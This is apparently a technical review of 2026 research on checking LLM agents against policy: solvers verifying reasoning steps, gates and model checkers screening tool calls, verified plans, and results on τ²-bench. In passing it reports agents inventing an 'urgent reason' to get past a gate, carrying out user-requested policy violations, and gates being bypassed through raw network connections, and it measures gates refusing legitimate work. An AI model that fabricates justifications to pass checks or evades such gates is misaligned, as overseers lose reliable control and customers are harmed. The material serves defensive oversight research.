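ARc checks an answer's claims against rules that people can review beforehand. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer, without a prepared rule base.

VeriCoT translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows from what the earlier steps established. If the step neither follows from them nor contradicts them, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. The solver then rechecks the step with that premise added.

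In the paper's example, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. The model writes that Charlie is at most 18 that year. This doesn't follow from his birth year until VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

for any person x and year y. The model next writes that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. That follows from the document's more generous limit of 21, and so does the conclusion that Charlie qualifies.

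Feng and colleagues expect that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the model had written that Charlie is at most 15. But the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with being at most 15, so the solver could report only that the step lacks support. VeriCoT would reject the step in either case, but calling it a contradiction would give the model the wrong explanation of its mistake.

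Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and the SARA tax cases:

| Test | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the solver's check is a useful sign of a correct answer on the logic puzzles but adds little on the biomedical questions, and most of the tax reasoning fails the check. The added premises are essential because people and models leave obvious steps unwritten. Without them, only 0.6% of the tax reasoning passed.

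The premises are also the weakest part of the method. VeriCoT looks for a premise that would make the model's step follow, so if the step is wrong, the premise may be wrong too. Another language model reviewed the premises for the tax cases and accepted 93.5% of those from the source text but only 83.9% of the common-sense ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the written reasoning or the premises are correct. But a person reading the premises would probably find a false one more easily than in a page of fluent argument.

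Feng and colleagues also gave the model VeriCoT's results and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share that passed VeriCoT's check rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. But the share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points on each test, and fell slightly on ProofWriter.

### Putting formal rules in the prompt

A company can also extract formal rules and give them to the model without running a solver. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) did this for questions about company accounts. They used ARc's first stage to produce more than 80 rules, such as the definition of return on assets as net income divided by average total assets, and put rules in the prompt of an agent that already had a calculator, Python and web search. The agent can ignore a rule, and no program checks its answer against the rules.

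Factual correctness, as scored by a language model, rose from 90.4% to 94.7%. The questions covered only four companies. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but its retrieval scores are all multiples of 1/21 or averages consistent with 21 questions. If there were 21, each question would count for about 4.8 percentage points, which is more than the 4.3-point gain.

The prompt printed in the paper contains only the English version of each rule, although Akinfaderin and Subramanian say they included the formal version too. A financial analyst could have written the same English sentences without formalising the rules, and the study includes no comparison with a prompt written that way.

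An and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale by giving their three judges the rules ARc had extracted. Replacing the policy document with the rules raised soundness from 98.3% to 98.9% and lowered recall from 29.0% to 24.7%. Giving the judges both the rules and the document lowered soundness to 97.6% and raised recall to 34.2%. Precision stayed within two points of the original 92.1% in both cases, so the rules mainly changed how often the judges approved an answer.

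## Checking an agent's actions before they are carried out

Unlike ARc, which checks what a model tells a customer, a gate uses trusted facts and the record of earlier events to check each tool call that an agent proposes. Speed is rarely a problem. Yu and colleagues measured about 3 microseconds per decision for their gate, and Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of under a millisecond for theirs.

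### The admission formula

Sankar and colleagues use three kinds of rules in LeanGuard. A permit marks a call as one the agent may make at all, a requirement must hold before the call can run, and a prohibition blocks the call whenever it applies. Let c be the proposed call together with the current facts and the history. For the permits p, requirements r and prohibitions f that apply to c, the gate follows the formula

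Allow(c) ↔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ … ∧ ErrorFree(c)

At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no prohibition may apply, and the gate must evaluate every relevant rule without an error.

Take the customer with the uninsured economy ticket booked 13 days ago. Suppose the agent has verified the customer's identity, looked up the reservation and obtained a "yes" to the cancellation. The formula then gives:

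| Part of the formula | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Cancelling is one of the agent's tools | true |
| Requirement: identity | The agent has verified the customer | true |
| Requirement: ownership | The reservation belongs to this customer | true |
| Requirement: lookup | The agent has read the reservation | true |
| Requirement: confirmation | The customer agreed to this cancellation | true |
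| Requirement: eligibility | None of the four grounds for cancelling holds | false |
| Prohibitions | The airline rules contain none | none applies |
| Errors | All the data loaded correctly | none |

The gate refuses an action if even one requirement is false, even when a permit would allow it. If the ticket were business class, the eligibility requirement would hold and the gate would allow the cancellation. The ban on ineligible cancellations is written as a requirement because Sankar and colleagues wrote all their τ²-bench prohibitions that way.

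The gate blocks any call without a permit, even if no rule forbids it. In the tests, it stopped 534 calls for this reason, nearly all from telecom agents trying to operate tools on the customer's own phone. In Palumbo and colleagues' gate, a denial always overrides an explicit permission, and a default chosen by the company decides calls that neither covers. If that default is "allow", a call that should be forbidden goes through when nobody has written a rule against it.

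LeanGuard also records an allowed call before the tool runs. If a payment request times out and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the record stops the agent from sending it a second time.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sankar and colleagues' proof covers the whole formula, including the error condition, so any call that the gate allows satisfies the Lean policy. This guarantee protects the real database only if the gate receives correct facts and every call with consequences passes through it.

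The second assumption can fail in ordinary software. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on the same two assumptions, and they acknowledge that an agent program could bypass their gate by opening a raw network connection.

The theorem compares the gate's decisions with the Lean rules, not with the English policy. Two of the Lean rules are stricter than the policy, including one that allows only one modification per retail order. These two rules alone stopped 164 calls, and the theorem counts all of those decisions as correct.

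### Who decides what counts as a violation

Sankar and colleagues replayed through the Lean rules 1,390 conversations in which agents had run without the gate. At least 33 calls, in 28 conversations, had changed the database in ways the rules forbid, compared with none when the gate was on.

LeanGuard's score of zero violations is guaranteed, because the rules it uses to block calls were also used to count violations among the calls it allowed. The result shows that the software works, but a gate with a mistaken rule would get the same score. By the same count, violations got through in 1.6% of conversations with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, compared with 2.0% with no guard. This comparison favours LeanGuard, because its own rules were used for scoring.

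A meaningful violation rate has to be measured independently of the gate. Yu and colleagues wrote a second set of rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, and scored the recorded calls with these instead of the rules the gate enforced. Their agent was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
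| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Violation rate if one "yes" can cover several announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The confirmation clause in the reference rules requires a new "yes" for every change, but an agent could reasonably list two changes and ask once. If the clause is read to allow this, the unguarded agent's baseline violation rate falls by almost half (last row).

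The same choice determines whether the gate prevented any legitimate work for the airline. The gated agent made only a third as many changes, after the gate refused 226 attempts. The number of compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113 if each change needs its own confirmation, but from about 223 to 113 if one "yes" can cover several. The retail result is clearer, because the agent made nearly as many changes as it did without the gate and far fewer of them broke the policy.

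### How far to trust the reference rules

Yu and colleagues checked their reference rules against Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on 160 calls. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were the model's factual mistakes, described earlier, and 43 came from different interpretations of the confirmation clause. Three were real violations that the reference rules had missed, such as a refund to a card that wasn't the original payment method.

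They added two retail rules to cover those misses and scored the runs again. The gated violation rate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. When the model checked the calls against the full policy, it flagged 14 more for breaking clauses that the reference rules still don't encode. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, but the 2.6% and 6.9% rates measure compliance with 16 and 11 rules respectively, not with the whole policy.

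The reference rules can also lead to an overcount of violations. They contain the same mistaken ban on basic economy cabin changes as the compiled rules, and ten of the 234 airline violations involved only that ban. Without those ten, the unguarded rate would be 63.5%, so this error hardly affects the conclusion.

Almost all the violations that got past the gate did so because the compiled rules didn't cover them. All three in the airline domain concerned baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 broke the two clauses that Yu and colleagues had added to the reference set. Another 14 involved confirmation, mostly because the compiled rule doesn't protect the customer's stored address, and five were changes to orders the agent hadn't looked up. An engineer could add rules for all of these.

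### A language model as the judge

Sankar and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge whether each conversation contained a call that broke the English policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate, 5.6% when the gate only refused the call, and 6.5% when the gate also told the agent which rule had failed. The difference between the two gated results could be due to chance.

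These percentages aren't comparable with Yu and colleagues' rates, which are per call, not per conversation. The judge is also one of the five models under test, so it grades some of its own work.

The gate had allowed every call in the conversations that the judge still flagged. In the runs with explanations, the judge objected to 97 calls:

| Reason for the objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge saw no valid consent, but the gate had a recorded confirmation | 38 |
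| The gate relied on facts that the judge couldn't see | 22 |
| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order | 14 |
| The agent transferred the customer to a human | 11 |
| The agent lacked consent for an action that the Lean rules don't require consent for | 7 |
| Other, including calls that only read data | 5 |

The second group includes mistakes by the judge. Some of its calls turned on roaming for phone lines abroad, where the gate had the line's location and the judge had only the conversation. In the first group, the gate sometimes relied on one of the faulty consent records described earlier. Most of the rest concern behaviour that no Lean rule covers. The remaining 6.5% is therefore a mixture of the judge's mistakes, faulty consent records and missing rules, and these counts don't show how large each part is.

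The benchmark's scorer is a weak substitute for either judge. Palumbo and colleagues searched 1,368 unguarded retail conversations for violations of two rules that the scorer doesn't check. In 17 conversations, the agent accessed product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those conversations received full marks. The airline and retail policies also allow only one tool call at a time. Agents made several at once in about a third of the airline turns that used tools, with or without the gate, because neither the gate nor the scorer applies that rule.

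### Refused work and task success

A gate can reduce violations by refusing calls it should allow. In the review that exposed the error in Yu and colleagues' basic economy rule, a model judged that 57 of 109 refused calls were permitted. For 48 of these, the dispute was over whether each change needs its own "yes". Of the other nine, three were clear mistakes by the gate, all caused by the basic economy rule, and the records supported the gate on the remaining six.

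The gate's effect on task success varied by domain. In the airline tasks, the success rate of Yu and colleagues' agent rose from 39.2% without the gate to 47.6% with it, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20% to 32%. In the retail tasks, its success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Average success across the three domains fell from 72.7% to 68.9% with refusals that gave no explanation, and to 70.9% with refusals that gave one. The second drop could be due to chance. The loss was concentrated in retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations. The extra limit on modifying an order may be partly responsible.

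The loss was much larger on DTap, a benchmark designed mainly to test security, where Sankar and colleagues' gate cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The gates in both studies did make agents much more resistant to malicious instructions planted in data. Sankar and colleagues had given the agent permission only to read the customer's records, so it couldn't complete a booking or a trade, and success in the travel, finance and legal domains fell to zero. In the medical domain, the gate blocked patient registrations, which accounts for about half of the lost tasks. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, success stayed at 75%.

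This result measures the tasks lost by withholding permission, not by checking each call against a policy. A company that issued permissions for bookings would lose fewer tasks, but its gate could also allow more bad bookings.

### How well an agent could score by changing nothing

Airline success rates need some care because refusal is the correct outcome for many of the tasks. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts 24 of the 50 airline tasks in this category, so an agent that refused every request could score up to 48%.

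In one of their experiments, withholding the conversation from a checker unintentionally caused it to block every legitimate change. The agent still succeeded in all four attempts on 23 of the 24 refusal tasks, but on no other tasks. It scored 46% overall, the same as GPT-5.4 with no checker.

In Yu and colleagues' airline results, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the gate raised the success rate from 22.8% to 46.8% and cut the violation rate from 86.9% to 7.1%. But the gated agent succeeded in 117 of 250 conversations while making only 28 changes, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. The gate prevented many wrongful cancellations and refunds, but the rise in success doesn't show that customers entitled to a change were more likely to get one.

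Retail is a better test because 107 of its 114 tasks require a change. Yu and colleagues report that the share of retail conversations in which the agent completed the task and broke no reference rules rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the gate. If one "yes" may cover several changes, the share without the gate is already 47.1%, and the improvement almost disappears. Either way, the gate didn't reduce the amount of compliant work the agent completed.

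### Results with frontier models

The most striking gain in success rate from a gate comes from an earlier version of Palumbo and colleagues' paper. Yu and colleagues report that the gate raised success on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98% (from 52 to 88 of 90 attempts).

The current version, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, covers all 164 airline and retail tasks and uses Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as agents. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. In both versions of the test, the agents also had the policy in their instructions.

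The gains are smaller because the gate rarely intervened. It refused at least one call in 68 of 600 airline conversations, which covered 150 combinations of task and model. In the 33 combinations where the gate refused a call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it was 84.8% with and without the gate. A company should therefore expect a large improvement on the minority of requests where the agent tries to break a rule and none on the rest.

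### Checkers that read the whole conversation

Many policy conditions depend on what the customer and agent have said. For example, a booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements they identified in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

They prove a simple limit for any guard that sees only the proposed call. Let p(H, A) be the probability that call A complies with the policy, given history H. Without the history, the lowest possible average squared error increases by

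E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

A gate that checks each call without its history makes an extra error equal to the average variance of the right answer among identical calls with different histories. Suppose half the customers behind a particular booking call had agreed to it and half had not. The right answer is then 1 (allow) in half the cases and 0 (block) in the other half, so the extra error is 0.25. More computation can't remove this error, but a gate that keeps a history of confirmations can avoid it if it records them correctly.

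Kang and colleagues use a second language model as the checker. Before each state-changing call, the checker receives the full conversation, the policy, and a checklist that another model has prepared for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short message on what the agent should do next, such as offering travel insurance before booking.

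The main measure is the share of the 50 airline tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts. When the same model served as agent and checker, this share rose by 12 percentage points (six tasks) for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 points (three tasks) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chance could explain the gain for some of the models, but the combined results support a real improvement.

Nearly all of the improvement came from better refusals. With the checker, all three agents handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly every time, up from 18, 23 and 18. On the 26 tasks that require a change, GPT-5.4 stayed at five, Gemini stayed at six and Sonnet rose from 13 to 15. The checker could stop GPT-5.4 from making a forbidden booking, but didn't help the agent complete more of the permitted ones.

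For comparison, Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which generates checks that are written in ordinary code and don't read the conversation. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 6 points but lowered Sonnet's by 14 and Gemini's by 4. With ToolGuard, Sonnet reliably completed 5 of the tasks that require a change, down from 13.

The model checker raised GPT-5.4's score by only one task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom. In airline, a separate checker raised the score by 12 points, while having GPT-5.4 review its own calls with the same policy and checklist raised it by 4.

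Yu and colleagues built their own version of this checker and compared it with their gate. Task success was similar, but the checker made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and the average conversation took 37 seconds instead of 21. When they used a local model as the checker, 16% of tasks succeeded five times in a row, compared with 32% for the gate. This difference matters for companies that can't send customer conversations to an outside provider.

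A language model is suited to checking conditions such as "the agent explained the price difference", which are hard to write as code. However, its verdict is not guaranteed to be correct and is harder to audit than a failed rule. A system can use both methods, with code checking the booking date and a language model judging the explanation.

### A small model trained as a guard

A company can also train a model to check actions. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to judge proposed tool calls. The model receives the user's request, the call, the policy, a description of the tool and the visible state of the system, but not the full conversation.

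They produced training examples by filling in rule templates such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500", generating requests that would keep or break each rule, and running the resulting calls in simulated software. They tested the guard on 1,070 conversations from new scenarios of a familiar kind and 304 from less familiar ones. Half of the requests in each set led to violations, and people reviewed the labels. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so the guard couldn't succeed by memorising a list of banned tools.

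The agent was Claude Sonnet 5. The first number in each cell is for the familiar kind of scenario and the second for the less familiar kind.

| Setup | Violations carried out | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Agent without the policy, untrained guard | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
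| Agent without the policy, trained guard | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard beat the prompted agent on both measures, but training also made the guard refuse more legitimate requests. The main comparison doesn't include the setup a company would most likely choose, an agent that knows the policy and also has a guard. The guard might catch many of that agent's remaining violations, or it might miss the same difficult cases as the agent.

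The rules in this test are also unusually easy to write as code. The researchers used a program to check the calls while building the dataset, and a gate could compare a transfer with a $500 limit without making mistakes. Shang and colleagues recommend their guard for policies that nobody has turned into code, and acknowledge that they didn't compare it with complete coded checks. Its 8% therefore supports using a small trained model where no coded rules exist, but not replacing coded rules with one.

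### Whether stronger agents still benefit

Yu and colleagues and Sankar and colleagues got their enforcement results with open models that are weak by current standards. The other two τ²-bench studies, by Palumbo and colleagues ("rule gate" in the table) and Kang and colleagues ("model checker"), used stronger agents. The table can combine their results because both report the share of the 50 airline tasks in which the agent succeeded on all four attempts.

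| Agent | Type of check | Without | With | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Model checker | 20% | 36% | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | Rule gate | 34% | 62% | +28 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model checker | 46% | 58% | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model checker | 48% | 60% | +12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Rule gate | 64% | 72% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model checker | 72% | 78% | +6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rule gate | 76% | 68% | −8 |

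The gain from checking actions mostly shrinks as the agent's score without a check rises. Agents that break fewer rules leave less for the check to correct. Part of the pattern could also be chance, because an agent that happened to do badly without a check would probably have done better on another run anyway.

The fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably chance too. The gate blocked nothing on 48 of the model's 50 tasks, yet the score on those 48 fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The gate can't have caused that fall, so a single model's score can differ by about eight points even when the gate has no effect.

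Current models are stronger than any in the table and may gain even less in average task success. But Claude Sonnet 5, a newer agent, still carried out 13% to 15% of the violations that users requested, even when given the policy. An airline that handles a million requests a year may care more about the number of improper refunds than about the average success rate, and a gate can prevent those refunds even if the agent rarely attempts them.

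### AWS Greenlight

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that checks an agent's actions before they are carried out. Greenlight was available in preview in early December 2026. It lets an agent use only the tools and network destinations that the company has allowed, and it blocks calls that violate the approved policies. The checks run outside the agent's software, so the agent can't change or bypass them.

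A language model drafts the rules from material the company selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would block. Once the rules are in use, Greenlight can propose updates based on recent activity, and people must approve these updates too.

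These features address several of the problems found in research systems. The preview of blocked calls resembles Yu and colleagues' replay test and should reveal rules that block too much, but a missing rule would be easy to overlook because it blocks nothing. Drafting rules from logs is also risky. If agents have been giving refunds that the policy forbids, a model could draft a rule that allows them, and the reviewer would have to know the policy well enough to object.

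Pogorelec reports no violation rates or refusal rates for Greenlight. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants it to check agents against thousands of lending policies and record the reason for each decision.

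## Verifying plans in advance and recovering from refusals

A gate checks one tool call at a time, so an agent can take only permitted steps and still reach a point where it can't finish the job. Suppose a customer used a gift card 21 hours ago to buy a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles and now wants to fly to San Francisco instead. The agent can't change the flights, but it may cancel the ticket and book a new one. The agent cancels, which the gate allows because the booking is less than 24 hours old. The refund will take five to seven business days. The agent then tries to pay for the new flight with the same gift card, and the gate refuses because the fare exceeds the $20 left on it. Both decisions are right under the policy, but the customer now has no flight. If the agent had checked the balance before canceling, the customer could have used another card or kept the old ticket.

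Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, list a similar trap in τ²-bench's retail policy, which lets an agent modify the items in an order only once. If a customer wants a different lamp and a different kettle, and the agent changes the lamp first, a gate can allow that change and must then refuse the second. The researchers, who also built the model checker described earlier, define the mistake precisely. Let L be the set of complete runs that follow the policy. A partial run τ is valid if some continuation ρ completes it properly:

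Valid(τ) ↔ ∃ρ (τρ ∈ L)

The agent's first mistake is the step that makes the run permanently invalid. The policy requires agents to collect all the changes before making the call, so the mistake here is changing the lamp alone, one call before the refusal.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate that applies this stricter test. It turns the policy into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the result. Software then marks the calls after which the agent can no longer comply. *POLAR* (2026) takes a narrower precaution and allows a call only after searching for steps that would undo it.

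A gate that only refuses calls also can't get an agent to make a required call that it has left out. In *MANTRA*'s compliance tests, 58% of the failed checks failed because the agent never made a required call, while 20% failed because it made a forbidden one.

### Proving a plan before running it

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) has the model write a plan before it calls any tool. To prepare for a domain, a model drafts formal rules from the policy. It also drafts a contract for each tool, with a precondition that the inputs must meet and a postcondition that describes the result. People then compare the rules with the policy clause by clause, correct them and add missing ones. This took a few hours for each benchmark.

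For each request, Soteria works in four steps:

1. The model writes a plan as a set of states joined by transitions. A transition makes at most one tool call and can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan can take it.
2. Dafny, a program verifier that uses Z3, checks every path through the plan.
3. If a check fails, the model receives the failed condition and revises the plan, up to eight times. If some rules remain unproved, Soteria uses the best plan it has and warns the model about them.
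4. The model carries out the plan while a monitor checks each call against the same rules.

The verifier checks three properties. Every call must meet its tool's precondition, given what the plan has established by that point. The plan must be able to progress, which means that every state must be reachable and at least one guard must hold whenever the plan reaches that state. Finally, every complete path must obey the policy.

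He and colleagues illustrate this with a faulty plan for cancelling an airline reservation. In simplified form:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)      → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since_booking(resv) → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                    → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                       → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id)                      → DONE
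```

The plan never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The policy rule says that for every cancellation c there must be an earlier check d, on the same reservation, that found no flown flights:

∀c ∃d (d before c ∧ reservation(d) = reservation(c) ∧ result(d) = true)

Dafny can test this without a real reservation because it treats `hrs` and the other variables as standing for any values the tools could return. It also keeps a log of the calls along each path. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains one cancellation and no checks for flown flights. The formula requires a matching check, so it is false for every customer who reaches that state. The path to `NOT_PERMITTED` passes because it contains no cancellation.

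Before any tool runs, Soteria returns the name of the broken rule to the model, and the model can add a state between `LOOKUP` and `CHECK_AGE` that calls the missing check and continues only if nobody has flown.

The progress check finds a different kind of error, a case that no guard covers. If the two guards were `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, the plan would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours ago, and Dafny would report the gap.

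During the run, the model sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears. The model can still depart from the plan, for instance to look up a second reservation the customer mentions, as long as the monitor detects no rule violation.

However, these three checks wouldn't necessarily protect the customer with the gift card, because a plan may end with the agent giving up. A plan that cancels the old ticket, finds too little money on the card and stops meets every precondition, never gets stuck and breaks no rule. To prevent this, someone would have to add a rule that the agent must confirm how the customer will pay before it cancels a ticket to rebook. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify, and Soteria rejects any plan with a loop.

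Other systems check plans with model checkers, programs that explore all the states a system can reach. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) does this for defences against malicious instructions and returns a counterexample that the agent can use to repair its plan. *Agentproof* (2026) applies similar checks to workflows that developers define in advance. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, of 18 such workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule requiring human review.

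### Where Soteria's gains come from

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve long sequences of work on files and documents. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, a language model that judged each call, and two rule-based monitors. Every run with Soteria obeyed every specification, while the best baseline did so on 93% of tasks. Task success, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher with Soteria than with the best baseline.

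The monitor guarantees full compliance here, as in LeanGuard's case, because it enforces the same specifications used for scoring. He et al. also corrected and added specifications while auditing the results. Some rules require a particular tool call, so an agent that infers from the reservation that nobody has flown still violates the rule if it doesn't call the checking tool.

Completion regardless of violations is a more independent measure. Each cell below gives the highest rate among the baselines, then Soteria's rate.

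| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 60.0% | 28.1% / 35.1% | 11.6% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% / 62.0% | 42.1% / 45.6% | 16.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% / 70.0% | 38.6% / 56.1% | 20.9% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% / 88.0% | 53.5% / 90.4% | 30.2% / 18.6% |

By this measure, Soteria helped most on retail tasks with Opus and never beat the best baseline on Toolathlon. The retail baseline is suspiciously low, because Sankar and colleagues' unguarded 4-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 86.0% of the same tasks. Some of the difference may be because He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort and had each model play its own customer. In 23 retail tasks, the unguarded Opus transferred the customer to a human instead of making the required change. A plan that names the change corrects this, but more reasoning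 might too.

He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the airline tasks to find out which one mattered. A sub-plan is a verified plan for a standard procedure, such as a cancellation, that larger plans can reuse.

| Configuration | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 32% |
| With verification | 46% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 38% |
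| With the run-time monitor as well | 60% | 62% |

The monitor raised the two models' success rates by 10 and 24 percentage points, while verification raised one model's rate by two points (one task) and left the other's unchanged. Much of the monitor's effect follows from the definition of success, which requires completing a task without violations. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, so its whole 24-point gain came from removing violations.

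Sub-plans made it easier to write plans that pass verification. For GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The ablation does not test the monitor without a plan. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, which received a translation of the same specifications. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget for plan repairs, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that proving plans in advance improves success is therefore weak. Proving them could still be worthwhile where a mistake is hard to undo, a benefit that an average over 50 airline tasks hardly measures.

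Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because it writes a new plan each time the customer sends a message. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole task, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

The simplest refusal contains no information except that the call didn't run, and agents often try again. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions.

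A gate can also return the rule that failed, along with a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The rule comes from the formal policy, but nobody has proved that the hint is right. Across the five models, this feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered more of the refused actions, meaning that they met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Recoveries rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of all refused actions. The share of recovered actions that belonged to tasks the agent went on to complete was about three-quarters both with and without feedback, so feedback helped by making recoveries more frequent.

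These rates look low partly because many refused actions should never happen. Sankar and colleagues sorted all 1,613 policy refusals by what it would take to fix them:

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool of its own, usually instead of one on the customer's phone | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
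| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

Feedback that names a missing condition is risky, because the agent may then falsely claim that the condition is met. Anand and colleagues found agents inventing an "urgent reason" so that they could book business class. Sankar and colleagues' gate would not accept such a claim, because it ignores the agent's own statements.

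In a third approach, the checker works out the correction itself. Given a refused call with arguments x, Sankar and colleagues' repair program looks for new arguments x′ such that

EditOK(x, x′) ∧ Allow(x′)

Allow is the gate's own decision, and EditOK is a separate condition meant to exclude edits that change what the user wanted. The program tries up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference and returns the first one for which it can prove both Allow and EditOK.

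It found a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those 88, it redirected a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded conversations, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs are often the right next step, but an agent that finds the correction unaided is probably also better at the rest of the task.

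In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, a checker predicts the state of the car after an in-car assistant's proposed actions and gives the model the exact calls still missing, such as closing two windows. With Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 53.3% of 30 hidden tasks, against 50.0% for the organisers' baseline, a difference of one task. It used more than four times as many tokens per attempt as the baseline. The assistant did worst on ambiguous requests, because code can check that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes" but not whether it should have asked.

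A system needs a stopping point in case repeated corrections fail. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allow a fixed number of retries, then alert a person and send them the whole interaction and all the feedback so far.

### Guiding every step with PolicyGuide

PolicyGuide tells the agent what to do next before it acts, instead of giving feedback after it has proposed a bad call. A language model turns the policy into a workflow graph of 104 to 158 steps, and people check the graph against the policy. Each time the customer writes, a second language model reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step for each open request, and sends the agent an instruction. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph between turns.

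With GPT-5.4 as both agent and guide, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts was:

| Domain | No guidance | Model checker on each change | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

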